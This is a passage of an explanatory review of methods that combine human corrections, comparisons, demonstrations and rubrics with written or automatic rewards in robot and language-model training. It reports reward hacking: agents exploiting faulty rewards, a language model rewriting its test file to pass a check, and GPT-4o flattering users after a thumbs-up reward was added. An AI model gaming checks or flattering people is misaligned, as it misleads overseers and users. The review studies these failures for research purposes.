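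Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether two critics were needed by varying the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 on simulated robot tasks. Success hardly changed with two critics, but with one it fell as the bonus grew. In a 20 by 20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck before reaching the goal.

### Why the bonus fades

Q-OIL's bonus automatically has less effect on training as human steps become a smaller share of memory. The program draws past steps at random from memory, so the bonus appears in training about as often as human steps appear in memory. If a person controls 3,000 of the first 10,000 steps and none after that, human steps make up 30 percent of the memory after 10,000 steps and 3 percent after 100,000. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that the optimistic critic approaches the task critic as this share approaches zero.

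This argument concerns the average over all steps and may not hold for each action. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, an action that only the person took would keep its whole bonus, however rarely it came up in training. The bonus shrinks when the robot takes the same action by itself. With 20 human examples of the action and 180 of the robot's own, the average bonus is a tenth of b. Q-OIL also has a separate imitation loss that pulls the policy towards the person's actions, with a weight that stays at 0.1.

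If the task reward is wrong, the correction might last only as long as the supervision, as with other human signals that fade. The robots in these experiments received a reward only for completing the task, so the study does not test whether takeovers can fix a wrong objective.

### How well Q-OIL works

In another study, four people supervised simulated robots on two tasks, using Q-OIL and five other methods. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

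A single person then supervised a real robot arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort. Each test had only 10 to 20 attempts.

Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared it with the same training without the bonus, which leaves the task reward and the imitation loss:

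| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Human control without bonus | Human control with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 attempts and the coffee result from 10, so the coffee figures amount to seven successes against three.

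Q-OIL's advantage depends on how good the supervisor is. In simulation, when the corrections came from a policy that always succeeded, most methods learned well and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, whose success rates were between 42 and 58 percent.

### Which action deserves the blame?

Other methods from 2026 also assume that human help is inconsistent, but they differ in how they handle it. Zhang and colleagues studied its timing by having two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

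They kept RLIF's penalty but changed how the robot deals with uncertain outcomes. Their critic estimates the distribution of returns for each action, and the robot picks the action with the best average after ignoring the most favourable outcomes. Suppose one action returns 8 in 80 percent of cases and −1 in the rest, while another always returns 6. The first has the higher average, 6.2, but ignoring the best 30 percent of its outcomes lowers that to 5.4, so the robot chooses the second.

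In a simulated box-arranging task, this method succeeded in 94 percent of attempts, 44 percentage points more than RLIF. People decided when to step in, but a trained program carried out the corrections. The result therefore shows that the method handles human timing, but gives little evidence of how it handles clumsy human actions.

*ROVE* places the penalty later, at the end of the period its operators need to adjust after taking over. Their hesitant movements then count as part of the failure instead of the recovery. In one comparison, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success at wiping the whiteboard from 65 to 50 percent, a difference of three attempts with 20 attempts per policy. A late penalty also makes more sense for a humanoid than for a simple arm, which an operator can steer almost at once.

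### Should the robot keep copying?

The sharpest disagreement is about imitation. Iavorskaia and colleagues start from a policy trained on demonstrations, freeze it, and train a second network to add small corrections to its actions. Part of the loss trains these corrections to match what the person did. Without that part, the success rate on the simple peg task was 20 percent after 30 minutes, compared with 100 percent for the full method.

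Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, found the opposite in a longer task, routing two branches of a cable with a robot. Their method learns a region around the actions that people have taken. Outside the region, it pushes the policy back towards a reference action learned from successful human experience. Inside, the policy is free to follow the critic. When they added a constant pull towards the reference action inside the region, the success rate after about 70 minutes was 45 percent instead of 90. The comparison uses one training run per version.

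The two results are compatible. Removing imitation left the robot in the peg task with much less guidance on how to correct its actions. The cable robot already had guidance from the region, and adding imitation kept it from improving on what people had shown it. The imitation loss also had as much weight as the reinforcement learning loss, whereas Iavorskaia and colleagues used a weight of 0.4 and Q-OIL uses 0.1. The region can also hinder learning. In a gear assembly task, the ReF-HIL robot succeeded in 95 percent of attempts with the region and 100 percent without it.

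Mo and colleagues vary the pull from state to state. They treat each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the robot's, and train the policy to move towards the one and away from the other. The strength of this push depends on the critic:

strength = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic rates both actions equally, the strength is 0.5. If the person's action is better by 1, it is 0.73, and if it is worse by 1, it is 0.27. A second network learns these strengths and keeps them low in states where nobody has stepped in.

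To simulate coarse help, Mo and colleagues had operators move the robot away from danger without bringing it closer to the goal. Their method's success rate at moving a sandbag fell from 68 to 52 percent, while that of SiLRI, which relies more on imitation, fell from 66 to 30 percent. This agrees with Q-OIL's finding that imitation suffers most when corrections are poor.

These methods are difficult to rank across studies because the same baseline performs so differently in each. HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 17 percent of attempts on each of the five tasks in the ReF-HIL study and never inserted a plug. On the five tasks in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), it averaged 83.67 percent and inserted a USB plug in 90 percent of attempts. People were in control for 54 percent of the time in those training runs. Tasks, training time and the amount of help all affect the result,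 so a large lead over HIL-SERL in one study may not carry over to another.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Because human supervision is slow, researchers often develop these methods with simulated supervisors. Luo and colleagues tested RLIF mainly with programs that usually intervened when a reference critic rated the robot's action well below the expert's. The people in the Q-OIL study behaved differently, and with human supervisors RLIF no longer outperformed HG-DAgger.

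Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that steps in more often when progress has stalled, and gave it a mediocre policy for its corrections. They ranked six versions of the learning methods by final success rate. The ranking was the same with the simulated supervisor as with the four real people, a rank correlation of 1.0. Supervisors that stepped in at random or in response to bad actions gave rankings that matched the human one less closely.

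The same model was poor at predicting individual takeovers in data it had not seen:

| Simulated supervisor | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Reacts to bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Reacts to stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

More than four in five of the model's predicted takeovers were false alarms. A model can still rank methods correctly if its errors affect them all in a similar way, but six methods, two tasks and four people are weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere. Two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL itself. The false alarms matter more for a method such as RLIF, where each one penalizes an action that no real person objected to.

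## Can people's comparisons repair a faulty reward function?

Picking the better of two runs takes less skill than controlling a robot. A program can learn a whole reward function from these choices, or use them to correct one that an expert has written. Correcting tends to take fewer comparisons, but nearly all the evidence for this comes from simulated people.

### From choices to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. They could pick the clip they preferred, call the two equally good or decline to compare them. A neural network called the *reward model* learned to assign rewards that explained these choices, while the agent trained on those rewards.

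The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952, connects rewards with choices. If clips A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = σ(R_A − R_B),

where σ is again the logistic function. Totals of 3 and 2 give the better clip a probability of 0.73, and totals of 5 and 2 give it 0.95. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' points predicting who will win.

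Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the sum of −log P over all choices. A choice with a predicted probability of 0.95 adds 0.05 to this sum, while one with a predicted probability of 0.05 adds 3.0, so unexpected choices change the model most. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. The predicted probability then can't exceed 95 percent, however large the difference in reward, so a single mistake can't distort the rewards much.

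The contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and 5 hours on each task. This was enough for agents to learn most of the tasks without receiving the original reward. About an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to describe in a formula. Chatbot developers later adopted the same approach.

The formula assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip, which is doubtful. In the maze from the first section, every move that doesn't reach the object has a reward of −0.1. A clip of an agent walking towards the object therefore has the same total as a clip of one walking away, and the formula predicts that people will pick each equally often. Most people would surely pick the first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Knox and others which found that *regret*, the amount by which actions fall short of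 the best available ones, predicts people's choices better than the sum of rewards. If people choose by regret, a program that uses the formula will learn something closer to each action's advantage than to its reward, the confusion described in the title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

### Keeping the proxy and learning a correction

Any true reward equals the written proxy plus some correction, g. If the proxy is wrong about only a few kinds of step, g is zero nearly everywhere, and learning g should take fewer comparisons than learning the whole reward. g replaces the expert reward in the formula for the combined reward. No one has to choose β, because the comparisons determine how large g should be.

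Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built a method on this idea in October 2025, which they have since revised. They call it *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, or PBRR. It also needs a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or one that imitates a few recordings. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent trains on the proxy plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. The program records runs by this agent and by the reference policy.
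3. A person compares each of the agent's runs with each of the reference runs.
4. A network learns g from all the comparisons collected so far.

The reference policy gives the person a contrasting behavior to compare against. If both runs showed the CoastRunners boat circling in its lagoon, the person could say which one circled better, but couldn't indicate that circling was the problem.

### Why the bad run goes down

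Suppose the proxy gives the agent's hacking run a total of 10 and the reference run 6, but the person prefers the reference run. Under the model, this choice has a probability of σ(6 − 10) = 0.018. Lowering the hacking run's total by 6 raises the probability to σ(6 − 4) = 0.88. Raising the reference run's total by 6 would have the same effect, because the probability depends only on the difference between the totals.

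PBRR's loss therefore has two parts besides the usual one for preferences:

- The first, with weight λ₁, penalises the squared correction to both runs in pairs that the proxy already ranks as the person does.
- The second, with weight λ₂, applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, and penalises only the squared correction to the run the person preferred.

In the example, the proxy is wrong, so only the second penalty applies:

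| Correction | Hacking run | Reference run | Probability of the person's choice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Lower the hacking run by 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Raise the reference run by 6 | 10 | 12 | 0.88 | 36λ₂ |
| Move each run by 3 | 7 | 9 | 0.88 | 9λ₂ |

The reward function can be changed to match a person's choice without a penalty only by lowering the reward for the run they rejected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that the rewards designers set are usually either right or too high. In most known cases of reward hacking, the reward function gives too much reward for something the designer didn't want.

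The choice also affects what the agent tries next. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 8 to a third behaviour that is better than both. If the hacking run is lowered to 4, the third behaviour has the highest reward, and the agent will try it in the next round. If the reference run is raised to 12 instead, the agent will copy the reference policy and might never discover the better option. Moving each run by 3 has the same drawback, because the reference run then has the highest reward, at 9.

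This method can also stop too early. Suppose a fourth behaviour is the best of all, but the proxy gives it only 5. In the next round, the person prefers the third behaviour to the reference, and the proxy ranks them the same way, so nothing changes and the agent never tries the fourth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. They divide both penalty weights by the number of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so the penalties weaken as such pairs accumulate and the evidence can eventually outweigh a wrong assumption.

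### Four faulty rewards

They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks in which other researchers had already shown that the written reward leads to hacking.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the agent does | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
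| Dosing insulin | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Steering cars onto a motorway | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the slip road so that traffic on the motorway stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts all tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Learned on a map with only a few of the tomatoes | 361 |

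The experiments compared PBRR with five alternatives. One learns a reward from scratch, as Christiano and colleagues did, but also receives runs from the reference policy. Another learns a correction to the proxy reward with the ordinary preference loss. Two more are these same methods with an added penalty for straying from the reference policy. The last trains on the uncorrected proxy with that penalty.

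After two updates, PBRR did much better than every alternative in three tasks and matched learning from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it equalled or beat every alternative in all tasks, and it always did better than its reference policy. The main comparison used only three training runs per method, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more. PBRR then beat each alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of every task except traffic. This standard is lenient because a lead could appear in any of several rounds, but no alternative significantly beat PBRR in any task once the comparisons had begun.

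Learning from scratch was unstable, and extra comparisons sometimes made the agent worse. In the tomato task, the run that reached more tomatoes was always preferred. After 1,800 comparisons, the model had learned to reward every step onto a tomato's square, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit. The agent then stood on one square and collected the reward repeatedly. Its performance recovered in later rounds, then fell again. In a simulation, researchers can pick a good round by checking the true reward, which isn't available to an expert who needs comparisons.

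Both parts of PBRR mattered. With the ordinary preference loss, it scored lower and was less stable. In the tomato task, that loss raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, so the agent went to those and did not explore the rest of the map. The other correction methods still learned more slowly than PBRR when they used its loss, except in the traffic task.

Performance hardly changed when the researchers replaced the reference policy with an untrained network that acts more or less at random. They conclude that the reference policy should reach different situations from the agent's but needn't perform well. The proxy does have to contain some information about the task. When PBRR started from a random reward function, it did not come close to the best policy in the tomato task. Proxies that were too harsh worked, although the repair then took more comparisons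 in the tomato task.

### Does the repair last?

A learned reward may work only for the agent that trained alongside it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) as showing that such rewards can fail to train a new agent from scratch. They therefore trained new agents on the repaired rewards in three of their tasks, and those agents performed nearly as well as possible.

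Training agents for longer than during the repair gave equal or better results in the pandemic and traffic tasks, but eventually worsened performance in the insulin task. One likely reason is that the comparisons covered only behaviour the agents had learned during the repair, and further training led to behaviour that nobody had judged. The researchers suggest training a new agent for as many steps as the agents received during the repair, which limits the damage but leaves the reward faulty.

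### A guarantee and its conditions

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the best policy under the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since the policy has not changed, the person has already compared its runs with the reference runs.
2. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so by that reward its runs have zero regret and are at least as good as any reference run.
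3. The repaired reward agrees with all of the person's choices, so the person also considers every one of these runs at least as good as every reference run.
4. The person judges by true regret, so the policy's average true regret is no higher than the reference policy's, and its true return is no lower.

The third and fourth steps of the theorem's proof require the person to judge by regret. If they judged by total reward, they could prefer a lucky run by the reference policy to an unlucky run by a better one.

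The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The person must never make a mistake and must judge regret against the best possible policy, which someone who needs a trained agent may not know. The comparisons must cover every run that either policy could produce, the network must fit all of them, and training must find the best policy. The experiments did not meet these conditions, since the choices were noisy and depended on total reward rather than regret. The theorem also does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. If the reference policy acts at random, a policy can match it and still perform very poorly.

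A second theorem bounds the reward lost during learning by a version of PBRR with extra exploration, assuming that a run's return is a linear function of known features. The experiments did not use the extra exploration, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Nobody was asked

In the PBRR experiments, a program compared the runs in place of people. It chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and the true reward. The learning algorithm used the same formula to interpret the choices, so its model of how they were made was correct, which would not be true with real people.

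Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much. At 4 seconds per comparison, as with Christiano's short clips, one round of the pandemic task would take about 7 hours, and comparing two simulated pandemics of 192 steps each would take far longer than 4 seconds. The 6,241 pairs come from only 79 runs by each policy, so it may be cheaper to have an expert watch the 158 runs and rank them.

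The researchers tested noisier choices in the tomato task. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but performance fell when they doubled the noise parameter. With the parameter doubled, the simulated person chooses correctly 75 percent of the time on a pair they would otherwise get right 90 percent of the time.

The PBRR experiments did not test consistent mistakes in people's comparisons. Comparisons, like corrective actions, can't repair an error that the expert shares with the proxy. For example, if both ignore the political cost of lockdowns, PBRR's first penalty discourages any correction to the rewards of runs that both rank wrongly.

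### Corrections with a limit

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but mainly to speed up robot learning. The starting reward can be a simple formula (such as the negative distance to the object), a program written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The method rescales this reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correction comes from a network whose final function keeps its output between −1 and 1.

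This limit should help when the starting reward is roughly right and some of the comparisons are wrong. In a simulated task where a robot presses a button, getting 10 percent of the comparisons wrong reduced the success rate of a method without a starting reward to 16.0 percent. With the distance formula, the robot succeeded in 98.8 percent of attempts. When 15 percent of the comparisons were wrong, the success rate was 2.3 percent without a starting reward and 46.0 percent with the distance formula.

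The same limit could prevent the method from repairing a serious fault. Suppose that, after rescaling, a hacking step earns 3 more than the intended one. The correction can subtract at most 1 from the hacking step and add at most 1 to the intended one, so the hacking step still earns at least 1 more. But the method can cope with some badly wrong rewards. It still reached 100 percent success when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the starting reward. The network receives the starting reward as an input, so it could learn that low values went with preferred behaviour.

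The PBRR tests included this method as the alternative with the ordinary preference loss. In the tomato task, its agent never got away from the sprinkler. The method compares only the agent's own runs, and all of them headed there. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons, so the reward rose along that route and the agent never explored the rest of the map. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the failure to this lack of exploration, but their version also kept the limit on the correction, which may have contributed. In the robot tasks of Cao and colleagues, by contrast, pursuing the starting reward already brought the agent closer to the goal.

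Cao and colleagues ran one test with real people. Five volunteers made 400 comparisons while a simulated robot learned to open a window, and it learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, a standard method that starts from scratch. However, the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers may have relied partly on that number. In another test, agents trained on simulated choices controlled a real robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, the arm picked up a block and moved it to a target in 95 percent of attempts, but it never succeeded with PEBBLE.

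### Treating the written reward as evidence

In an earlier paper, *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to make a written reward safer without asking the designer for anything more. They treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming the designer chose it because it produces good behaviour in the training environment. Any other reward that would have produced the same behaviour there is then just as likely to be the true one.

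In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map contains no lava, and the designer forgets to mention it. Suppose the true reward for a lava square could be −10, 0 or 10. All three values lead to the same behaviour in training, so the robot has no reason to favour any of them. If a shortcut across one lava square saves 0.2 in travel costs, its average benefit over the three possibilities is 0.2, and a robot that goes by the average will take it. They therefore had the robot judge each route by its worst case, which is −9.8 for the shortcut, so the robot goes around the lava.

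The same reasoning applies to features that occur together in training. In one test, two sensors always agreed about the terrain during training but disagreed about lava. The written reward used only the first sensor, but a reward based on the second would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. An agent that doubted its reward in this way might also hesitate to rely on a shortcut, although the doubt here is about the reward, not what a policy has learned.

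This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even "a giant pot of gold". The experiments used small maps and simple linear rewards, and no human designers took part. The method also depends on the written reward working well in training. The CoastRunners reward failed in the game it was written for, so a robot using this method would infer that the designer wanted the boat to go in circles. Comparisons could correct that inference, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that follow-up questions to the designer would be essential.

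### Combining several kinds of feedback

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, extend the idea of a hidden true reward to four kinds of human feedback. For each kind, a formula gives the probability of the feedback if a certain reward were the true one:

- For comparisons, they use the Bradley–Terry model.
- In demonstrations, the person is more likely to take an action with a higher action value.
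- Ratings go up when the return of a run crosses certain thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced.
- A person becomes more likely to stop the agent as its recent actions fall further short of the best ones.

The program searches for rewards that make all the feedback likely. It multiplies the probabilities, so nobody has to decide how much a demonstration counts relative to a rating. It estimates a reward for each state and action, and how uncertain that estimate is. A written reward could in principle be added as a fifth kind of evidence, using the formula from inverse reward design, but Baur and colleagues did not try this.

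Combining all four kinds of feedback gave the best or nearly the best policy in four of six simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone did better. Part of the advantage of combining feedback came from having more data. When every combination received the same total number of pieces of feedback, a single informative kind often beat a mixture in the three grid worlds, while mixtures did at least as well as the best single kind in the other three tasks.

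The formulas don't weight the kinds of feedback against each other, but each assumes a certain level of reliability in the person, and that assumption acts much like a weight. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when it is wrong. For demonstrations, the program assumed that the person would choose an action about 148 times as often as one whose value was 0.5 lower. The simulated person chose it only 1.05 times as often, which is almost random. The researchers also made the comparisons nearly random, added noise to the ratings and had the person stop the agent less readily than the program assumed.

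When comparisons, ratings or stops were faulty, the program that used all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90 percent of its normal performance in the two grid worlds that the paper discusses most fully. Programs that relied only on the faulty kind kept as little as 10 percent. Faulty demonstrations reduced the combined program's performance to between 38 and 50 percent of normal, even though the other three kinds were sound. Making all four faulty was about equally bad. The reliability of demonstrations is therefore especially important when an expert combines several kinds of feedback.

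All the feedback in these tests was simulated, and the faults mostly made it noisier or less frequent. None made it consistently wrong in one direction. MAVRL treats the four kinds of feedback as independent evidence about the reward, so if the same oversight affects all four kinds of an expert's feedback, MAVRL will count that oversight four times.

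## How are human judgements and automatic checks combined in training language models?

Developers who train language models also have to combine an environment reward with an expert reward. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and in the simplest case the whole answer counts as one action. For some tasks a program can check the answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests. Training on such checks is usually called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and the check serves as the environment reward. Human ratings, demonstrations and expert-written lists of criteria serve as the expert reward.

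An automatic check covers only some of what people want. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, and many questions that people ask a chatbot have no automatic check. Developers therefore add human signals, but they can weight these badly against the automatic checks just as easily as an expert can choose a bad β for a game.

### When thumbs-up became a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how this happened.

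OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward could favour agreement. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

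OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how it weighted the reward signals. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The thumbs data probably contributed, but proving that would take an experiment that removes one change at a time.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch looked good, but none of them measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. These ratings had also gone into the reward, so the trial partly repeated the reward's fault. Some expert testers, whose judgement had not gone into the reward, did notice the problem and said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong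 decision and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over such behaviour even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

### A reward that spread

A year later, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to another added reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

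OpenAI used a reward for playful language to train the model for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

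OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet the creatures also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The same network writes all the answers, so a habit rewarded on one kind of prompt can carry over to others. Some of the model's answers also became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same habit.

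### One batch of answers, five combinations

Many developers train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which doesn't need a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

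Suppose the model writes four fixes for a bug. The check gives 1 if a fix passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and a human rating between 0 and 1 measures how clear the fix is. Here are five ways to turn these scores into advantages:

- A weighted sum adds β times the rating to the check. The table shows this for β = 1 and β = 2.
- A gate adds the rating only if the fix passes.
- A product multiplies the check by the rating.
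- Separate normalisation turns each score into an advantage first, then adds the two.

| Fix | Check | Rating | Sum, β = 1 | Sum, β = 2 | Gate | Product | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, unclear | 1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Passes, clear | 1 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Fails, clear | 0 | 0.9 | −0.14 | 0.30 | −0.83 | −0.66 | 0.11 |
| Fails, unclear | 0 | 0.1 | −1.27 | −1.30 | −0.83 | −0.66 | −1.85 |

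With β = 2, training encourages a clear fix that doesn't work and discourages an unclear one that does. The gate prevents this, because a fix that fails gets no reward for being clear. The product also gives a failing fix no reward for clarity, but it still gives the unclear working fix a negative advantage, because that fix's reward of 0.2 is below the group's average of 0.25.

Normalising the two scores separately gives them the same spread. In this group the ratings vary less than the check results, so separate normalisation has the same effect as a sum with β at about 1.4. The equivalent β would be different in another group. If all four ratings lay between 0.50 and 0.52, those tiny differences would count as much as passing the tests.

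### Why normalise the rewards separately?

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed normalising each reward separately because normalising their sum loses information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, one of which earns neither reward. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both, so the better answer gets a stronger push.

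Some information still gets lost. In another of the paper's examples, two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The sums are equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the group. Liu and colleagues say their method would yield non-zero advantages here, but the two normalised rewards cancel out for every answer unless the rewards have different weights.

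In the main experiment, models learned to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length limit is a fixed rule, but like a human rating, it adds a preference that the correctness check does not measure. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters performed on AIME, a mathematics competition. With the gate, an answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

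| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Normalised sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, normalised sum | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate, separate normalisation | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only combining a gate with separate normalisation made the model more accurate than it was before this training. The competition has just 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points are uncertain, but separate normalisation also did better than the normalised sum on most of the other mathematics tests.

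Changing the weights worked much less well than the gate. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, and in a smaller model the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell. Reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and the difference became clear only at 0.25. The same could happen with a human signal if it is easy to satisfy, as it presumably is with flattery.

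### Learning from human examples what the check misses

Ratings aren't the only way to express preferences that a check can't measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human demonstrations instead. They train a second network, the *discriminator*, to tell human answers from the model's, and multiply two numbers to get the reward:

reward = check × D,

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. They call the method VARL, short for Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning.

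The discriminator keeps learning along with the model, so the reward changes as the model does. If people's answers have a certain feature with frequency h and the model's have it with frequency m, an ideal discriminator that looks only at this feature gives

D = h / (h + m).

Suppose people fix 90 percent of bugs with a small edit and 10 percent with a complete rewrite, while the model makes small edits only 30 percent of the time. A small edit gets a reward of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, and a rewrite gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 0.125. As the model makes more small edits, the two rewards move closer together, and both reach 0.5 when the model makes small edits 90 percent of the time, as people do. A fixed reward for small edits would keep pushing the model towards ever smaller edits.

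Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. In bug fixing, it raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50 to 65 percent, with edits about as large as those people make. A model trained on the tests alone reached a similar accuracy but rewrote programs from scratch, even though it was instructed not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

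No program can check a story, so a language model compared each one with a human story. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent, as judged by a language model not used in training. Training on the comparisons alone did slightly better, but more than half of the stories it produced had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of human stories.

In the third task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file, but the check was faulty because the model could also rewrite the file containing the test. Training on the check alone taught it to rewrite the test. A common safeguard is to add a penalty for diverging from a model trained on the demonstrations, but cheating still stayed above 96 percent. With VARL, cheating fell to 1 percent and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent.

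Multiplying matters here because a low value for either factor makes the reward low. Take a cheating answer that passes the check and has D = 0.05. Adding the two would give it a reward of 1.05, more than an honest failure with D = 0.9 would get, while multiplying gives it only 0.05. The gate in the bug-fixing table wouldn't help either, because it gives 1 to any answer that passes, so it protects the model only from a misleading rating. A product can also protect it from a misleading check. In the experiments, adding and multiplying worked about equally well for bug fixing, but multiplying did much better on the puzzles.

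The demonstrations for the puzzles came from another language model, not from people, and 10 percent of them cheated. In theory, VARL should not have reduced cheating below that level. If the model cheats less often than the demonstrations do, an ideal discriminator would treat cheating as a sign that a solution is a demonstration and give it a high D. Perhaps the discriminator was not ideal, or the model had stopped trying to cheat. Either way, an expert whose demonstrations contain a fault can't count on the same result. The discriminator also received only the finished files, so it could penalise only cheating that was visible there. Cheating might survive such training in a hidden form.

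The discriminator can also learn a shortcut. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories oscillated during training. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead, though someone still has to decide which features to describe.

### Rubrics

An expert can also write down what a good answer should contain. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model called the grader decides which criteria the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula. Criteria with positive weights describe things the answer should do, and those with negative weights describe things it should avoid. The reward is

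(weights of good points met + sizes of the weights of bad points avoided) / (sizes of all weights).

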